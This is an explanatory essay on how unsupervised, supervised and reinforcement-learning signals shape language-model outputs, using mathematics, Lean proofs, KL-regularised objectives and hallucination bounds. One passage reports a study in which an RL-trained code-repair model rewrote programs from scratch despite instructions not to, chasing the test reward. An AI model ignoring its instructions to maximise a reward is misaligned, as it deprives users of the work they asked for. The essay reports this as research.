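# How unsupervised, supervised and reinforcement-learning signals shape what a model produces: ideas, answers and formal proofs

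## Three training signals, three kinds of output, and the argument linking them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers train it through many small adjustments that make some outputs more probable and others less. The training signal is the information that determines which outputs become more probable. It can come from unlabelled text (unsupervised learning), from example responses that people have chosen for the model to imitate (supervised learning), or from scores on the model's own attempts (reinforcement learning). The three signals tend to produce different kinds of output, and the differences matter when deciding how far to rely on a model's output. Mathematics is a good place to study them because a program can sometimes determine whether a mathematical argument is correct.

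Take a small question: what is the largest whole number that divides both 180 and 168? A model might produce any of these.

- "Whatever divides both numbers also divides their difference, so try the divisors of 12."
- "12."
- `example : Nat.gcd 180 168 = 12 := by decide`

The line of code is a complete proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (software that checks mathematical arguments step by step). The claim, `Nat.gcd 180 168 = 12`, is that the greatest common divisor of 180 and 168 is 12, and `by decide` makes Lean prove it by computation. *Visored* (2026), a paper about a prover that accepts a restricted form of mathematical English, gives this line as the hand-written Lean solution to a problem from miniF2F, a standard benchmark for formal provers.

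The suggestion about the difference gives a reader somewhere to look, but no reason yet to believe any particular number. This suggestion is good, but a model can offer a useless one just as confidently. The bare 12 is definite and ready to use, but the reader can judge it only by how often this model gets such questions right, because a wrong answer of 14 would look no different. Once Lean has accepted the code, the reader need not trust the model, but they do need to trust Lean and to read the formal claim well enough to see that it matches the question. The code does not give them any understanding of why 12 is correct, and the unproved suggestion is more useful for that.

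### Ideas, answers and proofs

An *idea*, here, is a candidate claim, approach or construction that comes without sufficient grounds for accepting it. An *answer* is a definite response to a question. It may be right or wrong, and it need not show why. A *written proof* is an argument in ordinary mathematical language. For the question above, one such proof is that any common divisor of 180 and 168 divides 12, so none exceeds 12, and 12 divides both, since 180 = 15 × 12 and 168 = 14 × 12. A written proof gives its grounds, but a reader (or another model) has to judge whether they hold. A *formal proof* is written in a formal language such as Lean, so a program can check every step.

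An output's *warrant* is the grounds for relying on it. A lucky guess is true but has no warrant. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) distinguishes warrant from truth for advice whose correctness nobody can yet establish, and also distinguishes it from confidence and trust.

The difference between a plausible argument and a warranted one grows with length. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, supposes that a model gets each step of an argument right 99 percent of the time, independently of the other steps. An argument of 1,000 steps then comes out right with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. Models may well improve on that, so Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers, also imagines a system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them entirely correct. He would mine those papers for ideas, but he would not build on their theorems, since he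 could not tell which paper was the flawed one without checking them all. He would happily use a system that wrote ten papers a year with formal proofs attached, provided that he could read the formal statements. He holds to this even at 99.999 percent accuracy, which seems too strict for most purposes outside mathematics. It is arguably too strict inside it, given that published papers contain errors too. (His reply is that readers have ways of judging how far to trust a human author, and that these fail when every paper comes from one machine.)

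### What a language model is, and what each signal scores

Kontorovich describes a language model as a function that takes a context, which is a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), and outputs a probability distribution over all the tokens that could come next. His example is a sentence from a Harry Potter novel in which Harry doesn't know how to do something to the magical objects he is hunting, and the page ends just before the verb. To use illustrative figures, "destroy" might get 20 percent, "find" 7 percent and "sandwich" 0.003 percent. Training shifts these probabilities. A chatbot picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the context and runs the function again, until it picks a token that means stop. The pick is usually random to some degree, so the same question can produce a suggestion on one run and a bare number on the next.

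*Pretraining* comes first and typically uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of text from the web, books, code and documents, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). At each position, the training procedure scores the model by the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Pretraining is called "unsupervised" because nobody labels the text, though many researchers prefer "self-supervised". Nobody marks which sentences are true either, so the model is trained to predict common mistakes as well as common facts.

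Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from Lambert, the base model Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built from that base, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models produced the right name, so in this instance the later training changed the form of the output.

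*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with *demonstrations*, which are responses that somebody has chosen as good. The score is again a probability, the one the model gives to the demonstrated response, token by token. A different response gets no credit for being equally correct. SFT needs far less data than pretraining. By Lambert's figures, InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples in 2022, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024.

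*Reinforcement learning* (RL) requires prompts and a way to score responses, but not demonstrated responses. The model generates its own responses, each receives a score (the *reward*), and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, such as two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, and its prediction is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program sets the reward by checking the output, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Lambert classes the RLHF reward as a learned proxy and the RLVR reward as exact.

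"Exact" means only that the check follows fixed rules. A program that compares final answers gives full reward to a correct answer even if the reasoning before it is nonsense. A proof checker is much stricter. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) uses the Lean verifier, which returns 1 if the output proves the given theorem and 0 if it does not. Both set-ups count as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says the method was almost called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". "Verifiable" fits better because many different programs can pass the same test suite, so there need not be a single true answer.

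The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares the three signals to the contents of a textbook. The exposition corresponds to pretraining, and the worked problems correspond to supervised fine-tuning. The practice problems, which come with a final answer but usually no worked solution, correspond to reinforcement learning.

Pairing one signal with one kind of output is a simplification, because deployed models have generally been trained with all three signals. Karpathy (2025) described RLVR as a major new stage that developers had added without replacing the existing ones. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a system for writing Lean proofs. The developers fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter base model on examples of formal proof, some bare and some with the informal reasoning spelled out, and then applied RL on problems that were hard for the fine-tuned model but within its reach. A Lean proof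 from that system therefore reflects training on unlabelled text, demonstrations and reward. Different signals can also produce the same kind of output. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports two specialist models for written olympiad proofs, one trained with SFT and the other with RL from the same starting model.

### The argument

The simplification is still worth taking seriously, because there is an argument behind it:

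1. Training makes probable what its signal scores highly, and leaves unconstrained those features of an output that the signal does not score.
2. The three signals score different things: resemblance to text at large, resemblance to a demonstration, and success in a check.
3. So the outputs differ in what a reader can rely on.
4. So only outputs that come from training against a check carry a warrant.

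The argument has no obvious author in exactly this form, although parts of it have appeared elsewhere. The closest early version is probably in *AI safety via debate*, where Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) match supervised learning with P, the class of problems whose answers a computer can find quickly, and RL with NP, the class whose answers it can check quickly given suitable evidence. They argue that a supervised model can at best reproduce the answers its human trainer could have given (small unsystematic errors aside), while an RL model can solve tasks that the human cannot, as long as the human can judge the solution. They offer this only as an analogy. Verma (2026) divides the field differently in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, where SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge, and RLVR teaches judgment using a program.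 *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a lecture page from Oakland University, gives a blunter version: "SFT gives format, RL gives quality".

None of these three divisions gives pretraining its own kind of output, so the link between unlabelled text and ideas has the least precedent of the three pairings. The best-known image that includes all three signals is about their relative size. In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared unsupervised learning to a cake, supervised learning to its icing and RL to the cherry on top. *Lecture 5* of Lambert's course applies the image to pretraining, SFT and RL in language models, and adds that RL may now use enough computing power to be more than a cherry.

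Each step of the argument has something going for it and a serious objection against it.

Older work on images supports the claim about unscored features. Graves and Clancy (2019), in *Unsupervised learning*, point out that a network trained only to label pictures is liable to ignore whatever the label does not require, such as the background when the label always names something in the foreground. However, RL on a language model starts from a model that has already been trained, and the RLHF objective, as Lambert describes it, includes a penalty for moving far from that starting point. A feature that does not affect the reward may therefore stay roughly as it was.

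The three signals may not score three different things. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) notes that pretraining and SFT typically share one objective, predicting the next token in a fixed body of text, which would leave only two signals.

The inference from different scores to different grounds for relying on an output is harder to assess. A reader who knows only how a model was trained seems to learn something from it. A base model's text resembles what people write, and a model trained with RLVR has at least earned reward on questions of some kind. But the kinds of output do not match the training signals one to one. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that many provers begin with SFT on formal proofs, so they learn to write the most checkable kind of output by imitation.

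The conclusion about warrant is the boldest of the four, and the objection to it is that an output's warrant comes from checking that output, however the model was trained. Duede and Davey (2024) argue this for mathematics in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. They argue that because a language model's inner workings are opaque, its claim that a theorem is true gives at most inductive grounds for believing it, much like the claim of an inscrutable genius with a good track record. But if the model also stores a proof, and a checker whose workings people understand finds no error in it, then people can know the theorem is true, even if the proof is too long for anybody to read. That knowledge comes from the checker, and the model's training plays no part in it.

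Process reliabilism, a rival philosophical tradition that goes back to Alvin Goldman, would give training a role in justification. It holds that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies this to algorithms, arguing that a person can be justified in believing an output if the algorithm behind it is reliable. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that further evidence can overturn the reasons a reliable process provides. On this view, training against a check supports an output to the extent that it makes the model reliable, but it is not the only kind of training that can do so. If a model nearly always answers questions about common divisors correctly, its bare answer of 12 has some warrant, whether it learned the skill from reward, demonstrations or ordinary text.

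## What each training objective rewards

Writing down the quantity that each kind of training raises or lowers makes it clearer what the three signals score, and one example will do for all of them. Suppose that a base model, given a certain mathematics problem, tries approach A with probability 0.40, B with 0.30, C with 0.15, D with 0.10 and E with 0.05. A checker accepts solutions by C or E and rejects the others, so 20 percent of the model's attempts pass. (A real model chooses among a vast number of token sequences, but the formulas work the same way for five options.)

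### Predicting text and copying demonstrations

Pretraining minimises the *cross-entropy loss*:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σₓ Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

π is the model, x runs over the N passages of the corpus, and xₜ is the token at position t in x. π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to that token given the ones before it. Its logarithm is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. The token probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole passage, so the inner sum is log π(x).

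The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. The divergence is zero if P and Q agree and positive otherwise, and swapping them usually changes its value. If P is the distribution of passages in the corpus, KL(P ‖ π) equals the loss L(π) minus the entropy of the corpus, which does not depend on the model. Pretraining therefore minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, complains that many accounts do not state the direction of the divergence, although it governs how a model treats rare text and how prone it is to make things up.

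Suppose that solutions in the corpus use the five approaches in exactly the base model's proportions. A model that gave E a probability of zero would have an infinite loss, however well it predicted everything else, because it would treat 5 percent of the text as impossible. Inventing an approach brings a much smaller penalty. A model that puts 5 percent of its probability on a sixth approach that nobody in the corpus uses, and scales the other five down to make room, has a divergence of only about 0.05. So pretraining preserves rare approaches and allows some that the corpus doesn't contain, which is roughly what one would want from a source of ideas. However, as Aboulalaâ puts it, high probability means that something is typical, not that it is correct.

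SFT uses the same loss on demonstrated responses only:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(y | x)

The sum now runs over N pairs of a prompt x and a demonstrated response y. The direction of the KL divergence is the same as before, with the demonstrators' distribution in place of the corpus. Researchers often call this direction "mass covering", but it covers only what the data contain. If the demonstrator always uses approach A, the loss starts at −log 0.40, or about 0.92, and falls to zero as the probability of A rises to 1. Meanwhile, the share of attempts that the checker accepts falls from 0.20 to zero. If the demonstrator always used C, that share would rise to 1. The loss would fall to zero in both cases because it doesn't depend on the checker.

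### Reward, with a price on moving away

The usual RL objective for a language model, which training maximises, is:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(y)] is the average reward over responses the model itself generates. In the example, r(y) is 1 if the checker accepts the response and 0 if it does not. The *reference model* π₀ is typically the model as it was when RL began, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π₀.

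Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the distribution with the highest possible J is:

q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and remarks that fine-tuning researchers largely rediscovered it.

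The proof takes two lines. By definition, KL(π ‖ q) is the average, over the model's own outputs, of log π(y) − log π₀(y) − r(y)/β + log Z. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q),

an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also states exactly. Since β log Z does not depend on π, maximising J means minimising the KL divergence from the model to the target q. Pretraining and SFT minimise a divergence that starts from the data, whereas here it starts from the model.

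With β = 0.5, the target multiplies the probability of each accepted approach by e² (about 7.39), then divides the probabilities of all approaches, accepted and rejected, by Z (about 2.28).

| Approach | Checker | Base model | SFT on A only | RL target, β = 0.5 | RL target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rejects | 0.40 | 1 | 0.18 | under 0.001 |
| B | rejects | 0.30 | 0 | 0.13 | under 0.001 |
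| C | accepts | 0.15 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| D | rejects | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |
| E | accepts | 0.05 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Accepted share | | 0.20 | 0 | 0.65 | over 0.999 |

C and E keep their 3:1 ratio because both earn the same reward. Korbak and colleagues favour a Bayesian reading, in which the base model is a prior belief and the reward is evidence. This evidence counts against A, B and D but does not distinguish C from E, so their odds relative to each other do not change.

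The objective rewards passing the check and penalizes distance from the base model, with β setting the balance. At β = 0.5, the best model still fails a third of the time. A model that always succeeded, with C and E at 3:1, would earn the full reward of 1 but lose about 0.80 for its distance from the base model. Its score of 0.195 would be well below the best model's 0.41 and slightly below the 0.20 that the unchanged base model scores.

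This objective penalizes a model only slightly for leaving something out. Suppose a model matches the target for β = 0.5, except that approach E is deleted and the others are scaled up to fill the gap. The divergence from this model to the target is only about 0.18, and J falls from 0.41 to 0.32. The divergence from the target to the model would be infinite. The penalty under the RL direction (model to target) is small and finite, because the deleted probability moves to the remaining options and their terms grow. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, compares the two directions term by term and slightly overstates the result when it concludes that a model can shrink to a single option without penalty under the RL direction.

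Developers choose this direction for practical reasons. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that the direction that covers every option requires samples from the target, which are generally intractable to draw. In pretraining, the corpus supplies samples from the target distribution, but in RL, developers have only a model to sample from and a way to score its outputs.

The target formula also implies that an approach with probability zero in the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward, because zero times any number is zero. Giving it any probability makes J minus infinity, as *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes. Language models assign some probability to every token sequence, so exact zeros do not arise in practice. But with β = 0.5 and rewards of 0 or 1, no approach's probability can grow by more than a factor of 7.4. A correct approach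 that the base model tries once in a million attempts would stay below eight in a million at the optimum, and training would probably never sample it. *SAGE* (2026) describes the result as exploration confined to what the reference model already supports. A demonstration has no such limit, since the SFT loss on a response is largest when the model gives that response the least probability. Experiments with repeated attempts can measure how much the limit constrains real models.

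### How the updates differ

Training adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time, and the objectives differ more visibly in these adjustments than in their formulas. The gradient ∇ log π(y) is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of response y fastest. SFT averages this gradient over the demonstrated responses, giving each a weight of 1. This raises the probability of the demonstrated tokens, and other tokens lose probability only because probabilities must sum to 1.

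Policy-gradient methods, the standard family in RL, average (r(y) − b) ∇ log π(y) over the model's own responses. The baseline b is typically the average reward, which is 0.20 at the start of the example. A sampled solution by C then has a weight of +0.8 and becomes more probable, and one by A has a weight of −0.2 and becomes less probable. So RL can make a specific mistake of the model's less likely, which SFT can do only if somebody demonstrates the alternative. But if the checker rejects every attempt, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

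These updates help explain why RL can end up with one accepted approach when its ideal target contains two. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that the KL penalty prevents complete collapse at the optimum if the reference model gives every option some probability. This guarantees little, since that probability can be tiny. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) cautions against predicting the outcome from the direction of the divergence alone, because the penalty also helps define the target. The same paper shows that with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the target itself tends to be concentrated. In the example, if the base model preferred C to E by 999 to 1, the target would have the same ratio.

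Without the penalty, the objective does not even fix the ratio. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that any distribution over the correct responses is then equally optimal. Using only C, only E or any mixture of the two earns an average reward of 1, so the path that training takes decides between them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive that path for an idealised learner that adjusts one score per outcome and has no sampling noise. The log of the ratio between two outcomes i and j changes at the rate

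pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its *advantage*, meaning its reward minus the average reward. At the start, C has 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 and E has 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. C pulls ahead although the checker treats the two alike, because the model tries C more often. Following the equation through for all five approaches, the ratio of C to E has grown from 3:1 to about 10:1 by the time the accepted share reaches 0.65, and to about 180:1 by the time it reaches 0.99.

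Sampling adds to the problem. If each update uses eight attempts, E is missing from about two-thirds of the updates (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and in those updates it can only become less likely relative to C.

Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, but their theorem covers only expected reward. With the KL penalty included, their idealised learner would finish at the target, with C and E at 3:1. They regard the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Their remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of its outcome, which removes the advantage of common outcomes. They tested it on an artificial grid with several equally good regions, against GRPO, a widely used RL method that compares each attempt with a group of others. In two dimensions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, and the remedy reduced the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003.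 In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how language models' accuracy on a single attempt often rises while their chance of success in several attempts falls, which would fit the loss of approaches like E.

### Expert iteration

*Expert iteration* is hard to classify as either supervised or reinforcement learning. A model generates attempts, a checker discards the failures, and developers fine-tune the model on the rest, then repeat the process. Developers of formal provers have used this method. It uses the supervised loss, with no negative weights or explicit reward. But the model generates the demonstrations, and they are worth imitating because the checker accepted them.

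In the example, the surviving attempts use C three-quarters of the time and E one-quarter. Fitting them perfectly raises the accepted share to 1 in a single round. Korbak and colleagues describe the same kind of target for hard constraints, such as a chatbot that must never swear. They remove the forbidden outputs from the original distribution and scale up the rest. The RL target also approaches this distribution as β shrinks towards zero, and the last column of the table comes close to it. Filtering also makes it easier to draw samples from the target, at least when successes are common. Here one attempt in five is such a sample, but at one in a million the method would be unworkable on most budgets.

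With rewards of 0 or 1, no KL penalty and exact averages, the first update of expert iteration points in the same direction as the first policy-gradient update, which is a fifth as long because a fifth of the attempts pass. The methods then differ. Training on a fixed set of passing attempts keeps C and E at 3:1, however long it continues, whereas policy-gradient RL draws new attempts after each update, so C's lead keeps growing. The choice of algorithm therefore affects how often the model uses each accepted approach, but in both methods the checker determines which approaches are accepted.

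Conversely, an RL algorithm can get its information from demonstrations. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair faulty Python programs, using 22,000 examples with human-written fixes. SFT on the fixes taught the model to make small edits like a human programmer's, but not to repair programs reliably. RL with a reward for passing the tests gave much better repairs, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Training can therefore change features that the reward ignores. In another run, the reward came only from a second model, trained to distinguish human fixes from generated ones. Although this was RL, the results resembled those of SFT, with small edits and no gain in accuracy. Multiplying the two rewards raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent and kept the edits close in size to human ones.

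This result comes from one starting model and one task, and the demonstrations contained only corrected programs, without any reasoning. A richer set might have taught more about correctness. Still, together with expert iteration, the result suggests that the source of the information matters more than the name of the algorithm. Readers learn little from hearing that developers used RL unless they also know what set the reward, and SFT can mean copying either a person or attempts that passed a proof checker.

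### Why RL can help even when the objectives coincide

RL often beats simpler training on the same information, which is puzzling if the information matters most. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines this puzzle for human preferences. Developers can train the language model directly on people's choices between pairs of responses ("offline"), or they can go through a reward model, as in RLHF ("online"). The reward model learns about people's preferences only from those same choices, so going through it can lose information about the preferences but cannot add any.

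Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the detour makes no difference. If the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions, and training finds the exact optimum of each step, both routes end at the same language model. (The simplest version of the theorem leaves out the reference model and adds a bonus for randomness.)

Their experiments gave a different result. They trained models from the Pythia family to summarise posts, using direct preference optimization (DPO) as the loss on both routes. DPO raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. For the online route, the language model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. The online models did clearly better when GPT-4o judged the summaries. When the team varied the amount of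 preference data, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the result, which counts against the idea that extra samples just make the optimisation easier.

The explanation they find least evidence against is a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that for many tasks it is simpler to recognise a good output than to produce one. A simpler rule takes fewer examples to learn, so a reward model can learn to judge summaries from less data than a language model needs to learn to write them. RL then only has to search among the language models that are optimal for some simple reward model, whereas offline training searches among all language models. As evidence, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one of equal size.

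The hypothesis also predicts that the online advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging, and the online method gained at most about 1 percentage point. They then replaced the preference judgments with a score for word overlap with a human-written reference summary. Computing that score requires the reference, and a judge that has the reference could output it as the summary, so judging is again as hard as writing. The online method gained nothing in this test. These are good tests because the results could have contradicted the hypothesis, but they cover only one kind of task, and two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones in more than how hard they are to write compared with judging them.

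Swamy and colleagues explain how RL can help when its reward is derived from data that the language model could have learned from directly. A test suite or proof checker can add new information, because each time it runs on a new attempt, it establishes a fact about that attempt that may appear in neither the corpus nor the demonstrations. The verifier also doesn't have to be learned from examples, so the case for RL on checkable problems doesn't depend on whether simple judges are easier to learn, though it does require the model to produce some attempts that pass.

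## Ideas from predicting unlabelled text

Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts text, whether or not the text is true.

Suppose that in some corpus the phrase "the largest desert on Earth is" continues with "the Sahara" 70 percent of the time and with "Antarctica" 30 percent of the time. Antarctica is correct, if a desert is any region with very little rain or snow. The cross-entropy loss is lowest, at about 0.61, for a model whose probabilities match these frequencies. A model that gave Antarctica 0.95 and the Sahara 0.05 would have a loss of about 2.11. In practice the surrounding words help, since Antarctica is probably more likely in a passage that reads like a geography textbook. But the best prediction there is whatever such textbooks contain, including their mistakes.

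This is useful for collecting candidate answers, because the minority view appears in about three out of ten samples, but nothing marks those three as correct.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that predicting text well and writing truthfully are different goals, even when the same probabilities are used for both. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, but a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences about people's lunches will mostly write falsehoods.

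### Calibration and truth

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which the forecast is 30 percent. Kalai and Vempala define a similar property for language models: the statements that a calibrated model generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in natural text. The definition covers statements rather than tokens because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Calibration on words would also be a weak requirement, since old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, meet it and still write mostly gibberish.

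Even for statements, calibration is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day meets it. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that any single sample is correct. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a calibrated model can do no better than spread its probability over the 365 dates, so a date sampled from it has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

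*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple reason to expect calibration from pretraining. A model might put 70 percent of its total probability on the statements whose individual probability exceeds some threshold, when those statements make up 80 percent of the text. Scaling the group up to 80 percent, and everything else down to match, would lower the loss by about 0.026. Closing any such gap lowers the loss, so a model flexible enough to make the adjustment should finish training with only a small gap.

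Kalai and Vempala reproduce measurements from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated, and the model after reinforcement learning was less so. But choosing between four letters is very different from writing free text, and Kalai and Vempala concede that calibration over statements may be intractable to measure. The argument from the loss is fairly convincing, but there is little direct evidence for the kind of calibration their theory needs.

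### How often a calibrated model must be wrong

The *Good–Turing estimate*, a statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next statement from a source will concern somebody new. It equals the share of statements so far whose subject appears exactly once. For example, a corpus might contain ten statements about birthdays: five about Albert Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's, and one each about two other people. The estimated chance that an eleventh statement would concern somebody new is then two out of ten.

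A calibrated model therefore has to devote about 20 percent of its output to birthdays it has never seen. Nearly all of that 20 percent is false, because far more of the unseen claims are false than true and nothing in the corpus indicates which are which. The argument holds even if the model memorises the birthdays of the two people mentioned once, because those single mentions are only used to estimate how much the corpus is missing.

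Kalai and Vempala proved a bound of this kind for a model that generates text without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that respond to questions and may reply "I don't know". With probability of at least 99 percent over the choice of facts and training data,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the model's error rate and sr is the *singleton rate*, the share of the N training examples whose question receives a definite answer exactly once. The number of possible wrong answers is m (the smallest such number if it varies between questions), and δ is the calibration gap described above.

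For birthdays in a fixed format, m is 364. If N is 100 million, the singleton rate is 20 percent and calibration is perfect, the error rate is at least 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18 percent. This bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm with an error rate of at most about 20.1 percent. If N is only a million, the third term grows to 0.118 and the lower bound falls below 8 percent.

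They derive the bound from a more general result that relates writing statements to judging them. Any base model can be used to judge statements, by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging an equal mix of true statements and random errors, apart from correction terms like those above. Where the facts have no pattern, the model's judgments are close to guesses and wrong nearly half the time, so what it writes is wrong nearly all the time.

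The term δ gives a way out. A model that only repeated statements from its training data would make no errors, but it would put all of its probability on statements that make up 80 percent of the text. Its δ would be 0.20, and the bound would require no errors at all. A question-answering database that replies "I don't know" to everything else is another example that Kalai and colleagues give. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an experiment deliberately moved probability towards well-learned facts, which made calibration worse and reduced the number of false statements. So false statements are unavoidable for a calibrated predictor, but not for language models in general. (Later training can remove many of them, although tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing.)

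The theory also makes strong assumptions. In the 2023 version, training documents are drawn independently from a source that never changes, each contains at most one fact, and none contains a falsehood. These simplifications mostly strengthen the result, since training on real text, which contains mistakes, should produce more errors. The theory also assumes that, after training, all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, which limits where the result applies. This assumption fails wherever facts follow rules, as in Kalai and Vempala's example of people who eat the same lunch every day. Whether an article reference is real does not follow from rules, but references usually appear many times, so the bound does not predict invented ones either.

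*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts systematic facts with the publication date of *The Shining*, which no rule determines and which a model can learn only through repetition. Rules do determine that 572 is less than 120,523, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get such facts wrong. Their bound therefore predicts no particular rate of false theorems. A model's mathematical mistakes come instead from a poor fit to the rule, a computation that is too hard, or mistakes in the corpus. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight chat model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

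The definition of a false statement is also a problem. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in this framework is anything the source of the documents could produce, and everything else is a hallucination. A correct theorem that nobody would have written down therefore counts as a hallucination, just as a wrong birthday does, so some of what the framework classes as hallucination might be the most valuable ideas.

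### Variety before and after further training

If pretraining gives a model its range, further training on demonstrations or rewards might narrow it. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested this by comparing the base model Llama 3.1 with four further-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three of the versions came from the Tülu 3 project: one after SFT, one after preference training with DPO, and one after the full recipe, which adds RL. The fourth was Meta's chat version.

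They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable replies. The further-trained models strongly favoured 7, as people do, and deviated from an even spread roughly ten times as much as the base models, or more. But 7 was the base models' most common choice too, so the later training seems to have strengthened an existing bias. When the models produced ten numbers in a row, some of the larger further-trained models gave a more even spread than the base model, but they did so by avoiding repeats, which a truly random process does not do.

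The models then played 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors, and also a hiding game, against a program that had access to the probability of each move and always chose the best reply to the most likely one. Scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
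| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The third experiment comes closer to testing ideas than a count of unpredictable moves does. West and Potts took five four-line poems on each of four subjects from three of the 70B models (base, full Tülu and Meta's chat version) and collected 720 pairwise judgments from people. A base-model poem won for originality in all four contests, and none won for pleasantness. If the three models were equally good, a given model would win all four contests about 1 time in 81, so the result is suggestive, but four contests are very few. Picking the best of several poems is a fair imitation of how people use a source of ideas. The typical base-model poem did badly, with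 a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 for overall preference.

People's preferences in these contests correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). This fits the account in *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that models lose variety because raters systematically favour familiar text, and training on their ratings then concentrates a model on its most typical responses.

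The formula for the RL target shows how much a mild taste of this kind could matter. Suppose that raters add a bonus to the reward equal to α times the log of the base model's probability for the response. The target then becomes proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r(y)/β)

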